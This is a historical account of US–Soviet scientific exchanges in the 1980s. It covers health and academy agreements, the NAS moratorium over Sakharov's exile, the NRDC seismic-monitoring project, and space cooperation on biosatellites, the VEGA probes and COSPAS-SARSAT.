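Koop made his trip before Wyngaarden, reversing the order the State Department had planned. He met the health minister, Sergey Burenkov, twice and visited Moscow and Leningrad with a delegation that had never been to the Soviet Union. He was home by the time his report on AIDS came out in October 1986. On 12 November he thanked Burenkov and enclosed a copy of the report in *Letter from C. Everett Koop to Sergey P. Burenkov* (1986). Koop named AIDS and giving up smoking as the subjects on which the two countries would gain most from exchanging information. Neither had been a main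 heading of the old programme. He also asked for more contact between individual scientists and suggested that Moscow allow greater access to the American private sector.

Wyngaarden was due in Moscow that November. Before he left, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg sent him background on biological weapons and asked him to take two American reports on vaccines. In his note, held by the National Library of Medicine (1986), Lederberg mentioned official resistance in Washington to the latest Soviet account of "Sverdlovsk '79", an anthrax outbreak that American officials suspected had come from a weapons laboratory. A health visit could therefore also help the two governments discuss a much more sensitive subject, which they had few easy ways to do.

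Koop's visit was the first new high-level activity after the freeze. It came at most seven and a half months after the reactivation and eleven months after the Geneva summit. If Heckler passed on the American decision in May 1984, as she was authorised to do, the visit followed about 29 months later, and most of that time was spent waiting on Bonner's case. By November 1986 the committee's eighth meeting had been postponed from late that year to April 1987, at least eight years after the seventh.

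Both agreements came up for renewal soon after that date. The governments evidently extended the health agreement, because two medical academies cited it the following January as a basis for their own agreement. The academies did not mention the artificial-heart agreement, so its renewal is less certain.

The Institute of Medicine, the medical counterpart of the NAS, and the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences made a five-year agreement, dated Moscow, 15 January 1988, which the National Research Council reprints. Their presidents, Samuel Thier and Valentin Pokrovsky, or their representatives, would meet at least once a year to choose fields and review progress. The visitor's side paid for travel to Moscow or Washington, and the host paid for lodging and travel inside the country. Workshops would bring together about ten specialists from each side for three to five days.

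A memorandum signed at the same time listed four possible themes: alcoholism and drug abuse, HIV, polio, and the health effects of radiation released into the environment. Radiation was an obvious choice less than two years after the Chernobyl accident. Compared with the heart and cancer programmes of the 1970s, the list focused more on public health problems that had become more urgent or that Soviet officials had become more willing to discuss.

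The Associated Press report *U.S., Soviets Pool Health Effort*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes Thier and Pokrovsky signing a five-year agreement in Washington in October 1988 on AIDS, drug abuse, alcoholism and polio. The length, signatories and subjects match those of the agreement dated January, so this was probably a second ceremony to launch the programme or confirm its contents.

The academies set a small initial quota of 12 person-months a year for individual exchanges, plus workshops. By comparison, government health exchanges had amounted to about 70 person-months in fiscal 1982, in the middle of the freeze. The new agreement was more important as a second route for medical cooperation than for the volume of exchanges, because the two academies could plan their own work without waiting for the government committee to meet.

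Regional institutions also looked for partners. An article in the records of the Alaska Legislature describes plans for a five-year medical exchange between the University of Alaska and a Soviet academy, covering nutrition, chronic stress, the effects of alcohol and how people adapt to northern climates.

Demand from Soviet scientists grew more slowly than the political announcements had suggested. According to The Scientist's *Government Briefs*, NIH's short-term exchange programme did not have more Soviet applicants than places until its eighteenth year, around 1990. Gray Handley, who helped run the programme, said NIH had never needed a ceiling before because "we could always count on the Soviets to limit themselves".

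## The two academies of sciences

Governments decided when to restart the exchanges agreement and the health programme, but the NAS, a private body, made its own decisions about its work with the Soviet Academy. It suspended part of that work in February 1980 because of Andrei Sakharov's exile, and decided to resume it in 1985, while he was still in exile.

### Sakharov's exile and the partial moratorium

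Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he became the country's best-known campaigner for human rights. On the afternoon of 22 January 1980, police stopped the Academy car that was taking him to work, and KGB officers ordered the driver to the Procurator-General's office. A deputy procurator there read him a government decree, according to the underground bulletin A Chronicle of Current Events in *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (1980). The authorities sent him to Gorky, a closed city about 250 miles east of Moscow.

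The NAS's own history, from its operating arm, the National Research Council, misdates both ends of Sakharov's exile, placing the start in 1979 and his return to Moscow in about 1988. Gorbachev decided to let him return on 16 December 1986, according to Mervis in *Sakharov Release May Bolster Ties with West, Say Activists*. A newspaper report of 24 December, *Unrepentant Sakharov returns to Moscow*, describes about 200 foreign reporters and old dissidents greeting him at the station. The second error matters more because it suggests that the NAS cooperated for years while Sakharov was in Gorky. The NAS signed a new agreement only about eight months before his release, and the first of its new workshops in basic science took place a year after he came home.

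The NAS council voted ten to three in February 1980 to suspend joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months, as Nature reported in *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union* (1980). Some of the three dissenters had apparently wanted tougher measures, such as a year-long suspension. The first meeting affected was one on lasers at the University of Arizona, planned for early March, to which the organisers had invited 20 Americans and 15 Soviets. Three more meetings had been planned for the six-month period.

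Members had repeatedly asked the council to act, although it saw "no long term national benefit" in adjusting exchanges to every political event. Its acting chairman, the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, sent a telegram to the Soviet Academy's president, Anatoly Aleksandrov, hoping that Sakharov and his family would be safe and free to move, and that circumstances would soon allow the full programme to return. This linked the exchanges loosely to Sakharov's treatment, but Moscow could not tell from the telegram exactly what would end the suspension, whereas Washington's later condition about Yelena Bonner concerned one specific decision. The council extended the moratorium after the six months and kept it until 1985.

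### What continued

The council left individual visits to each scientist's conscience, and scientists made different choices. David Apirion, an American microbiologist, travelled to the Soviet Union under the academy programme in 1980. The police jailed him for a night because he had openly visited people the government would not let emigrate and had raised their case at the start of a lecture in Kyiv. *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* (Doel, 2025) reports that he never took part again and condemned the exchanges as unethical. John Imbrie, a climate scientist at Brown University, polled colleagues about a symposium to be held in Siberia that July under the environment agreement. One thought a small personal protest was due, while another was more frightened by anti-Soviet propaganda at home. The State Department unofficially offered the group a way to withdraw,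 but four of them went.

The National Research Council describes the individual exchanges as continuing "unabated", which is true of the policy but overstates the numbers. Exchanges fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s, which the council attributes to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that paid for them. In 1983, 26 American scientists went to the Soviet Union and 13 Soviets came to the United States, according to Physics Today's March 1988 report on the academies.

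Those visits still produced good science. The American mathematician Louis de Branges worked with colleagues in Leningrad on his proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, a problem open since 1916 about the size of the coefficients of certain functions. Another joint team found evidence that Siberia lay on the equator during the Cambrian period, roughly 500 million years ago.

The academies had an agency-level agreement, which they had usually renewed every two years since 1959. The last one before the break dated from 1980, and they did not replace it when it expired. Individual exchanges continued through informal one-year extensions, according to *US and Soviet academies sign agreement* (Physics Today, June 1986). The oceans agreement, by contrast, stayed in force while almost all the work under it stopped. NSF money and a routine for nominating visitors did more to keep people travelling between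 the academies than a valid agreement would have done.

### The arms-control committee

The NAS also exempted talks on arms control, which its council considered too important to suspend. In May 1980 it set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control, with 16 members under Marvin Goldberger, president of the California Institute of Technology. The NAS proposed joint discussions to the Soviet Academy in June and again in August.

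A top-secret Communist Party file, the CPSU Central Committee's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (1980), records how Moscow handled the offer. The Soviet Academy told the party that Thomas Malone, the NAS's foreign secretary, saw such talks as one way to restore the meetings that the Americans had broken off. Because the Academy wanted permission to proceed, it had a reason to present the Americans as eager to reconcile. But if it reported Malone correctly, then within months of the suspension a senior NAS officer was looking for a way to resume the meetings.

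The party's Secretariat approved preliminary talks on 16 December 1980. It told the Academy to clear its list of delegates and their instructions with the Foreign Ministry, then submit them for approval. The talks were track two, meaning talks between unofficial experts, often with their governments' knowledge. On the Soviet side, they were unofficial mainly in name. This made the channel less free but more useful to the Americans, who could expect their arguments to reach people in power.

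The two groups held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first regular meeting in January 1982. By early 1983 Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy, was discussing a ban on antisatellite weapons with Richard Garwin of IBM and other Americans. Frank von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), credits these discussions with helping to persuade Moscow to stop testing such weapons in August 1983. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, knew many of the participants and favoured such contacts, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

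The groups met in Washington on 1–3 April 1986. Roald Sagdeev, director of the Soviet Institute of Space Research, led the Soviet delegation, and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky led the American one. Minutes kept by the National Academy of Sciences (1986) record discussions of halving nuclear arsenals, verifying limits on mobile and cruise missiles, missile defence and the military balance in Europe. Joshua Lederberg, who had first raised biological weapons with the group almost two years earlier, complained that no other forum existed for the subject, and the two sides were planning a special subgroup on it. The academies signed their new general agreement on the first day of the meeting.

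### Resuming while Sakharov was in Gorky

Frank Press, the geophysicist who was president of the NAS, had wanted to resume the suspended work since 1984. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, objected publicly that Moscow would get its workshops back without releasing Sakharov. He was speaking in May 1985 at a meeting of the Andrei Sakharov Institute on Capitol Hill. According to *Soviet Scientists Called 'Star Wars' Hypocrites* (Gertz, 1985), Perle thought the United States was about to restore exchanges and wanted it to wait until Sakharov was free.

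Perle also accused leading Soviet scientists of hypocrisy. They had signed a letter against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's 1983 programme for missile defence, partly in space, while some of them were designing Soviet missiles, submarines and missile defences. But Perle distrusted scientific exchanges in any case, so Sakharov's release would probably not have won him over. He later told Congress that the Soviets were using exchanges to steal technology, and gave the Apollo–Soyuz docking as an example.

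Some scientists also wanted progress on human rights first. Activists had urged American researchers to refuse all cooperation until Moscow resolved the cases of imprisoned scientists and of refuseniks, people it would not allow to emigrate. A few Americans declined to receive Soviet visitors as a result. Abrams wrote in The Scientist that whether to make human rights a condition of exchange was one of the field's major controversies.

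After long debate, the NAS council decided in 1985 to restore a broad programme. It concluded that its contacts with the Soviet Academy had dwindled so much that it could no longer hope to get the Academy to intervene effectively for anyone. The NAS could have foreseen this, since a 1977 review panel under the economist Carl Kaysen had listed the chance to raise human rights abuses among the benefits of the exchanges.

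The council had a good case for ending the boycott. A boycott puts pressure on the other side only while it has something to lose, and after five years the Soviet Academy had adjusted to doing without joint workshops, while Sakharov was still in Gorky. But the same argument applies to any boycott that lasts long enough, so a government that expects its critics to reason this way can wait for the boycott to end.

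The restored contacts did little to help individual scientists at first. The Soviet Academy began to answer American enquiries about particular scientists, but its leaders would intervene only for former Academy employees, who made up less than a tenth of the names on American lists. In many other cases they replied that the person had once had access to state secrets. Privately, some Academy officials told American visitors that they would be happy to see all the refuseniks leave.

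In interviews after his release, Sakharov gave Western academies some credit for it, according to a letter Press wrote at the time. Both sides of the 1985 argument could cite this in their favor, because the NAS had protested for five years and then spent a year rebuilding relations. Physics Today had found no direct evidence that the April agreement was tied to any high-level understanding on human rights. Gorbachev also had wider reasons to release the country's most famous dissident, so the sequence of events does not show which approach helped more.

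### The 1986 agreement and the money behind it

Press concluded the agreement without asking the Reagan administration's permission, although he kept the State Department informed. The exchanges agreement signed at Geneva had encouraged the academies to renew their ties, but an NAS team had already negotiated a draft during 1985. The academies signed the final version on 1 April 1986, just over four months after the summit.

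The agreement ran for two years. Each academy could send up to 20 scientists a year for visits of one to twelve months, within a limit of 50 person-months. Scientists whom the host academy invited by name did not count toward that quota. Up to six academy members a year could make shorter visits. The academies also planned up to four workshops in each country over the two years, each with about ten participants from either side. The 1985 draft had envisaged twelve in all.

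The main change from earlier agreements was in how the agreement was managed. Officers of the two academies had to meet at least once a year, in alternating countries and with a set agenda, and the academies had to formally review the whole agreement after two years. The American negotiators of the exchanges agreement had fought for a similar annual meeting in 1984.

Soviet officials welcomed the renewed interest as long as the academies kept to science and left human rights alone, a condition the NAS could not accept. The two sides settled on a short clause about "the environment affecting cooperation", which the National Research Council describes as clearly directed at human rights. The wording was vague enough for Moscow to sign, and it also suited the annual meetings. Press's principles, which he set out for Congress the same year, called for yearly discussions of how to foster cooperation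 within the Helsinki Accords, the 1975 East–West agreement that included human rights commitments. The NAS now raised its concerns regularly while work continued, whereas earlier it had suspended work until conditions improved.

The NAS also had money ready. The NSF was prepared to keep providing about $400,000 a year, which covered 50 person-months of visits in each direction, plus staff and related costs. In 1984, before the council decided to resume, the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a private American charity, had given the NAS $3 million up front for ten years of work with the Soviet Union and China. Investment earnings eventually raised the total to more than $5 million, most of which went to the Soviet programme.

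Federal money had sustained the individual visits through the freeze, while the MacArthur grant let the NAS try new kinds of activity without asking Congress or an agency for funds each year. American reviews of cooperation in the 1970s and early 1980s had repeatedly found that the work suffered when funding rose and fell with political relations.

New activities began within a few months. At Yalta in 1986, specialists from both countries drew up a list of energy-saving projects, choosing subjects by their likely effect on energy use and by whether the two sides had comparable skills. The projects included district heating, diesel engines and welding. The Americans also toured power and mining sites in Siberia for ten days as part of the energy programme. A first meeting on economic reform, in Moscow in 1987, went badly. The Soviet economists were still committed to central planning and had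 little new to offer, and the Soviet side had also brought leading engineers who could contribute little on macroeconomics.

### Ten workshops and a missing institute

In 1986 the academies chose eight subjects in basic science for workshops, the most the agreement allowed. They eventually held ten workshops between December 1987 and November 1989. NAS staff drew on reports from the chairs to evaluate the workshops on the importance of the topic, the strength and balance of the two teams, and any work that followed.

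| Workshop | Date and place | Rating | Main comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter theory | December 1987, Santa Barbara | 3 stars | Outstanding; led to a continuing project |
| Lasers in photochemistry | March 1988, Santa Barbara | 3 stars | Highest level of laser research |
| New approaches to vaccines | April 1988, Moscow | 2 minuses | Opened a dialogue, but the two sides had very different orientations |
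| Dense plasmas | May 1988, Santa Fe | 2 stars | Major success; collaboration began |
| Earthquake prediction | October 1988, Moscow | 3 stars | Linked seismologists with specialists in nonlinear systems |
| Planetary sciences | January 1989, Moscow | 2 stars | Very good workshop, disappointing site visits |
| High-energy astrophysics | June 1989, Tbilisi | 1 star | Teams poorly matched, but collaboration began |
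| Plant molecular biology | October 1989, Washington | 2 stars | Good contacts between scientists |
| Structure of the eukaryotic genome | October 1989, Tbilisi | 2 stars | Very good, but too few young Soviet scientists |
| String theory | October–November 1989, Princeton | 3 stars | Very high level |

The organisers graded their own workshops, so the absolute scores deserve some scepticism. The differences between fields are more informative. Four of the seven workshops in physics and earth science earned three stars, but none of the three in biology did. This fits a 1985 White House assessment that rated Soviet scientists as comparable to Americans in mathematics, laser physics and most of theoretical physics, but weaker in molecular biology, though likely to narrow the gap. Theorists also had little need for the laboratory access that Soviet hosts were often unable or unwilling to provide.

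The vaccine workshop failed because the Soviet side kept a large part of the country's biological research out of it, which the evaluators did not know. The Americans were disappointed by the work their hosts presented and by the institutes they visited afterwards, and learned of the omission only a few years later. Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that worked on biological weapons behind a civilian front, had some of the basic research skills that the workshop was meant to discuss. The American organisers could not have invited its scientists, because few people in the West knew it existed.

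The arms-control committee had not uncovered Biopreparat either. When Lederberg raised biological weapons in April 1986, the Soviet delegate Ustinov replied that the countries at the last review of the treaty banning them had been satisfied with its implementation. Lederberg had hoped that joint study would rebuild confidence and lead to cooperation in medical research. The Americans could learn through scientific contact what their Soviet colleagues were allowed to discuss, but it was a poor way to detect a programme that the state was hiding.

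Several of the better workshops led to longer projects that the scientists ran themselves. The academies endorsed these projects, helped with visas and sometimes supported funding applications. By 1990 the condensed matter project had brought two young Soviet researchers to the University of Illinois and one to Florida. Soviet physicists studying solar neutrinos were visiting the University of Pennsylvania and an American gold mine that housed a detector. Within several years scientists could arrange such projects without help from either academy.

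### The five-year agreement of 1988

Press and Guri Marchuk, Aleksandrov's successor as president of the Soviet Academy, signed a five-year agreement in Moscow on 12 January 1988. It replaced the 1986 agreement, which was due to expire three months later. Mervis's *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets* describes the two texts as nearly identical. The quota stayed at 50 person-months a year, but the academies could now exceed it if there was demand. They would review the arrangement after two years.

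With the longer term, the academies would not have to renegotiate every two years, when a political quarrel might give one of them a reason to stop. The other improvements were promises from Marchuk's side of easier access to Soviet universities and to laboratories outside the Academy, and of a four-week summer workshop for scientists under 30. The workshop was unusual for an institution whose members were about 65 on average.

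Soviet treatment of human rights was changing faster than the text. Press came home with a promise of a more relaxed policy on refuseniks, and thousands received permission to leave in 1988. At a press conference with Press in Moscow, Marchuk became the first Soviet official to admit publicly that the country's human rights record was unsatisfactory and that many scientists had suffered. In October the Soviet Academy elected Sakharov to its governing body, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sakharov Elected by Soviet Science Academy*.

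The NAS had attracted money partly because it could reach Soviet scientists whom others could not. That advantage disappeared as visas became easier to get and American universities, companies and agencies made their own arrangements with Soviet institutes.

### A new channel for seismic monitoring

One of the fastest Soviet–American projects of the period was a new one. On 28 May 1986 the Soviet Academy and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group founded by lawyers, agreed to set up earthquake-monitoring stations around each country's main nuclear test site. They wanted to show that scientists could verify a ban on underground tests. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing in the summer of 1985, but the Reagan administration refused to join him and argued that nobody could check a ban reliably.

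*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), by the NRDC physicist Thomas Cochran, describes how quickly the project moved. Cochran presented the plan at a Moscow workshop on 22 May, and Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea six days later. The NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks, borrowed most of the first instruments from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and got an American export licence in little more than a week. Its team reached Moscow on 4 July and opened the first station, at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) confirms the opening date.

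The formal Soviet endorsement came when the Americans were already in Kazakhstan. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986), also dated 9 July, told the Foreign Ministry to inform Washington of the government's support and ordered the party's propaganda department to arrange an interview in *Pravda* and a television report. Moscow clearly wanted the project for political as well as scientific reasons. *Sovetsko-amerikanskii proekt po monitoringu podzemnykh yadernykh ispytanii* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian-language history, reports that two powerful Soviet institutions, the Defence Ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons, had opposed agreements with the Americans on monitoring tests. Velikhov's personal relationship with Gorbachev was therefore a great advantage.

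The people who arranged the NRDC project had known each other for some time, although the NRDC itself had no earlier agreement with the Soviet Academy and did no seismology of its own. The project is therefore less of a counter-example than it first appears to the idea that a quick restart needs a remnant of earlier cooperation. In 1983 Soviet academicians wrote an open letter to American scientists about missile defence, and only the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an arms-control campaign group, answered directly. Velikhov invited the FAS to visit. It accepted, although it had joined the partial boycott over Sakharov, and its chairman, von Hippel, was in the group that went that November.

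At a Copenhagen conference for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth in autumn 1985, Velikhov told von Hippel that Moscow might let foreigners place seismometers in the Soviet Union. Von Hippel's 1989 article dates the conversation to September, but a later account by Cochran and others gives October. Cochran wrote to both leaders early in 1986, but the Soviet Foreign Ministry found his plan unacceptable and he nearly gave up. Jeremy Stone of the FAS suggested trying the Soviet Academy. At a meeting in Virginia in March, a Soviet delegation under Sagdeev liked the idea. A month later, von Hippel met Velikhov in Moscow, and they agreed to hold the May workshop.

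The new agreement drew on existing contacts, an existing technical design and some existing sources of money. Velikhov and Sagdeev both also took part in the arms-control talks that the NAS had exempted from its moratorium. The design came mainly from Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey, who had been trying to expand a seismic agreement between his agency and the Soviet Academy. His own plan needed US government support, as did a rival plan from an international group of legislators. The workshop chose the NRDC because it could start without that support. The private donors included the MacArthur Foundation, which had already financed the NAS programme.

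The lack of government backing became a problem when Soviet scientists needed to come to the United States. The Associated Press (1986) reported that American officials barred them from the proposed sites in Nevada and California on the grounds that they did not represent the Soviet government. The administration offered to lift the restriction if the scientists first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred way to measure explosions, which used a cable buried close to the bomb. Moscow refused. The Soviet seismologists got seven-day visas and chose the three American sites in California from slides, maps and rock samples.

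The Soviet side also imposed limits. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, an official flew to each Kazakh station a few days before every test and sealed the instruments. Because of delays in getting the team back to restart them, the stations were off about half the time that spring. Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the project was meant to detect secret tests and the Soviets were now telling the NRDC about their tests in advance.

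The measurements also helped with a second dispute, over American accusations that Moscow had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit set by a 1974 treaty on underground tests. American officials had estimated the size of Soviet explosions from the strength of the seismic waves, but the rock beneath Kazakhstan absorbs less of a wave's energy than the rock beneath Nevada. Amramina and Pilipenko report that a Soviet test therefore produced waves more than twice as high as an equal American one at the same distance. Once seismologists corrected for this and took account of later measurements of nuclear explosions at both sites, they found no Soviet violation. They also found that three stations 200 to 300 kilometres from a test site could detect explosions of around 0.01 kilotons. Specialists had expected most of these results, so the project's main achievement was to demonstrate them in public, on Soviet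 territory that Western scientists had never been able to monitor up close.

In September 1987 the teams set off chemical explosions to calibrate the Kazakh network. The Soviets then proposed keeping the three stations and adding five more at distances of over 1,000 kilometres, according to a November report in Physics Today. The matching American network began full operation only in early 1988, about a year and a half after the first station opened in Kazakhstan.

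## Space contacts that continued without an agreement, 1982–1986

NASA is a government agency, so it could not set its own policy on Soviet contacts as the NAS did. After the space agreement lapsed in May 1982, it needed both a legal basis and State Department approval for any work with Moscow. American experiments still flew on Soviet spacecraft in 1983, 1984 and 1985. Each surviving contact had another basis, such as an older agreement between agencies, a partner in a third country or a multilateral project.

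### What the lapse ended

The joint working groups disbanded and the two sides started no new projects, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study for Congress. The groups had covered five fields: weather satellites, weather rockets, the natural environment, the Moon and planets, and space biology and medicine. Only the last two still had bilateral projects in 1985.

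The most ambitious project had ended earlier. When the two governments renewed the agreement in 1977, they planned to study docking the American Space Shuttle with a Soviet Salyut space station, perhaps in 1981. Morgan recounts in *Competition, Cooperation, and Compromise* that NASA postponed the project indefinitely in September 1978, and that it collapsed when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

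American planetary scientists lost a relationship with their Soviet counterparts that had been improving. They had struggled for years to get complete data and advance notice of Soviet missions, but by 1982 Soviet hosts were taking Americans into their laboratories for the first time and showing them instruments and performance figures. Thirteen scientists described this to the Office of Technology Assessment at a workshop in May 1984. All had worked on the joint programmes, so they had a stake in defending them, but they were also frank about the earlier difficulties.

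### The 1971 agreement and the biosatellites

NASA and the Soviet Academy had made an agency-level agreement in January 1971, more than a year before Nixon's Moscow summit. Soviet officials wanted a general text, but NASA insisted on specific tasks because a 1962 agreement with the Academy had produced disappointing results. The two sides agreed, for example, to exchange lunar samples, coordinate weather-satellite work and share medical data from crewed flights more regularly. They set up the five working groups for this work. The governments built their 1972 agreement on this framework, but the 1971 agreement did not depend on the 1972 one.

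In a memorandum of 16 January 1985, John Zimmerman of the State Department's Soviet office wrote that the remaining bilateral space work was either done privately, with government approval, or carried out under the 1971 agreement. A draft note to Moscow from March 1985 likewise describes joint research since 1982 as supported by arrangements between NASA and the Academy. Both documents are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Space Programs*. Since the working groups had begun under the 1971 agreement, their disappearance probably owed more to American policy than to any legal obstacle.

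The main activity under the 1971 agreement was a series of Soviet biosatellites, uncrewed spacecraft carrying animals and plants. The table lists the flights with American experiments up to 1986. The dates come from Connolly, Skidmore and Helwig (1997), in *Final Reports of the U.S. Experiments Flown on the Russian Biosatellite Cosmos*, and the first three counts from the Office of Technology Assessment.

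| Spacecraft | Flight | Days in orbit | American experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 782 | 25 November–15 December 1975 | 19.5 | 11 |
| Cosmos 936 | 3–22 August 1977 | 18.5 | 7 |
| Cosmos 1129 | 25 September–14 October 1979 | 18.5 | 14 |
| Cosmos 1514 | 14–19 December 1983 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Cosmos 1667 | 10–17 July 1985 | 7 | At least 1 |

The freeze probably did not cause the four-year gap in biosatellite missions after 1979. Connolly and colleagues describe a 1992 flight as the eighth consecutive biosatellite mission with joint experiments, which suggests that the Soviet Union launched no others in the series during the gap. The freeze had a clearer effect on the number of American experiments, which fell sharply.

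Cosmos 1514 flew three months after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner. NASA had planned its part before the space agreement expired, so officials could treat the flight as work left over from the agreement. The spacecraft carried two young rhesus monkeys, ten pregnant rats, fish and plants. The Soviet Union limited the flight to five days because it was the programme's first with monkeys. American researchers studied the monkeys' blood flow, calcium metabolism and daily rhythms.

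The Office of Technology Assessment counted four American experiments, while Mains and Gomersall counted five in *US monkey and rat experiments flown on the Soviet Satellite Cosmos 1514*. They may have defined an experiment differently, since the Office also called its four "medical research devices", and the American work included behavioural tests of newborn rats after the flight.

American and Soviet specialists worked together more closely on Cosmos 1514 than they had before the agreement lapsed. On earlier missions, the Americans had mostly delivered self-contained packages to Moscow and explained how to look after them until launch. For this flight, engineers had to connect much of the American equipment to Soviet spacecraft systems. American specialists also helped transfer data and specimens after the landing.

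The 1985 flight needed new permission. Zimmerman recorded that Mark Palmer, a senior official in the State Department's European bureau, had recently approved another mission in a letter to Kenneth Pedersen, NASA's director of international affairs. Cosmos 1667 flew that July, four months before the Geneva summit. According to an online summary from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, American researchers wanted to measure pressure and blood flow in the carotid artery, which supplies the head, and the United States provided all the instruments. The 1971 agreement could therefore be used for another flight in an existing series if the State Department agreed.

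The United States had good reason to agree because it had no biosatellites of its own. NASA was not flying primates at the time, and Zimmerman considered the Soviet data extremely useful for understanding how spaceflight affects the body. The Soviets provided the spacecraft and received advanced American instruments. Soviet researchers also continued to send NASA bone scans from Salyut missions, which lasted much longer than American flights.

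The workshop scientists thought the life sciences had been the most successful field of cooperation even before the lapse. Each side had something the other lacked, the instruments rarely raised fears about technology transfer, and the officials in charge had enough autonomy to carry out their plans. The specialists had also built trust over many years. This all made the flights easier to defend when relations were bad.

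### American instruments on the VEGA probes

In December 1984 the Soviet Union launched two VEGA probes, which were to pass Venus in June 1985 and Halley's Comet in March 1986. NASA was not sending a spacecraft to the comet, and Zimmerman thought putting an instrument on a Soviet probe might be the only way for Americans to take part directly.

The Office of Technology Assessment's July 1985 study lists three American experiments on the probes, which were already in flight. John Simpson of the University of Chicago developed a counter for comet dust, and John Hsieh of the University of Arizona developed a mass spectrometer to identify uncharged gas near the comet. Boris Ragent of NASA's Ames Research Center was responsible for a nephelometer, which measures the light that cloud particles scatter back towards it.

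None of the three was there under a US–Soviet agreement. Simpson worked with West German scientists, who included the dust counter in a package from the Max Planck Institute. The State Department approved the arrangement in 1984 as a private activity. Hsieh's spectrometer went through Hungarian partners.

The Office of Technology Assessment says the nephelometer also went through Hungary, but it more likely reached the probes through France. Ragent designed it for the Venus balloons. *NASA Receives First Signals From Soviet Vega Space Probes*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes the American team working with Jacques Blamont, the French scientist who initiated the balloon project. The Office's own list of American space projects records the tracking of the balloons as a joint project with France.

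The nephelometer returned data, which is especially strong evidence that it flew. Each VEGA probe released a balloon into the atmosphere of Venus, one on 11 June and the other on 15 June. *The Venus Balloon Project* reports that the balloons drifted at an altitude of about 54 kilometres and travelled a third of the way around the planet in 46 hours. *Vega 1 and Vega 2 Balloon and Lander Archive* (Lorenz, Crisp and Huber, 2020) explains that the instrument package under each balloon weighed only 6.9 kilograms and that its batteries limited how long it could work.

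Scientists from all three countries published the results together. *Overview of VEGA Venus Balloon in Situ Meteorological Measurements* (Sagdeev, Linkin and colleagues, 1986) reported downward winds of up to 3.5 metres per second, which sometimes pushed the balloons as much as 2.5 kilometres below their normal height. Cloud readings came only from the first balloon. They changed along with pressure, temperature and light as the balloon sank, so the researchers concluded that conditions in that part of the cloud layer depended strongly on altitude.

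The evidence for the other two instruments is a record that they were aboard. Zimmerman confirmed that the probe carrying Simpson's counter had launched successfully. He did not mention Hsieh's spectrometer, so the only evidence that it flew is the Office of Technology Assessment's list.

The Americans also helped track the balloons. Robert Preston and colleagues at JPL used radio telescopes far apart on Earth to measure each balloon's position and speed precisely. Because the balloons drifted with the air, their movement showed the wind speed.

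Going through other countries also made the cooperation easier to deny. Soviet news organisations either ignored the American instruments or said that the United States had no part in the mission. Washington could describe the work as private or as cooperation with an ally. Zimmerman, however, wrote that American scientists had found ways to work with Moscow through French, Hungarian and even Bulgarian partners, with "some collusion on the part of the NASA leadership". He thought space might be the only field of exchange in which the United States worked with the Soviet Union more through multilateral than bilateral channels.

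### The Halley's Comet group

Several countries were sending spacecraft to Halley's Comet, and coordinating the missions would make them more useful. In 1981, before the space agreement lapsed, NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA), Japan and Interkosmos, the Soviet body for international space cooperation, set up the Inter-Agency Consultative Group. The group was informal and had no overall treaty. Its members made agreements in pairs, and NASA had one with ESA but none with Interkosmos. Moscow did not officially recognise the American role in the group.

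The group's most important joint project was Pathfinder, which used the Soviet VEGA probes to guide ESA's Giotto spacecraft. ESA wanted Giotto to pass close to the comet's nucleus, but gas and dust hid the nucleus from telescopes on Earth, so astronomers could not predict its position accurately enough. The VEGA probes would arrive first and locate the nucleus. Any error in a probe's estimated position would carry over to the estimated position of the nucleus, so NASA tracked the probes precisely with its large antennas in California, Spain and Australia. ESA could then correct Giotto's course before its encounter about a week later.

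Each participant in Pathfinder contributed something the others needed. NASA did not have to send hardware to Moscow, and ESA was an intermediary that benefited from both governments' work. The comet's fixed schedule also helped, because the work could not wait for relations to improve. Officials who blocked the tracking would have harmed a European mission and gained little against Moscow.

Soviet astronomers also took part in the International Halley Watch, which American scientists had set up to coordinate ground-based observations around the world. In September 1985, Soviet scientists were due at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to follow an American spacecraft's flight past another comet, Giacobini-Zinner.

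### Search-and-rescue satellites

COSPAS-SARSAT, a satellite system for finding ships and aircraft in distress, was the most practical of the surviving contacts. It combined SARSAT, which the United States, Canada and France developed, with the Soviet system COSPAS. Agencies of the four countries signed a memorandum of understanding in 1979 that took effect in 1980. The Ministry of Merchant Marine signed for the Soviet Union, so this agreement was separate from NASA's arrangements with the Soviet Academy.

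A ship or aircraft in trouble switches on a radio beacon, and a passing satellite relays the signal to a ground station. The received frequency changes as the satellite approaches the beacon and then moves away, just as a siren changes pitch as it passes a listener. The station uses this change, known as the Doppler shift, to calculate the beacon's position, and then alerts rescuers. In early trials, the system located existing beacons to within about 20 kilometres and a new type to within 2.5 kilometres. Satellites could also store messages from the new beacons until a ground station came into range, which made worldwide coverage possible. False alarms were the main problem, making up 98 per cent of alerts on the older frequencies.

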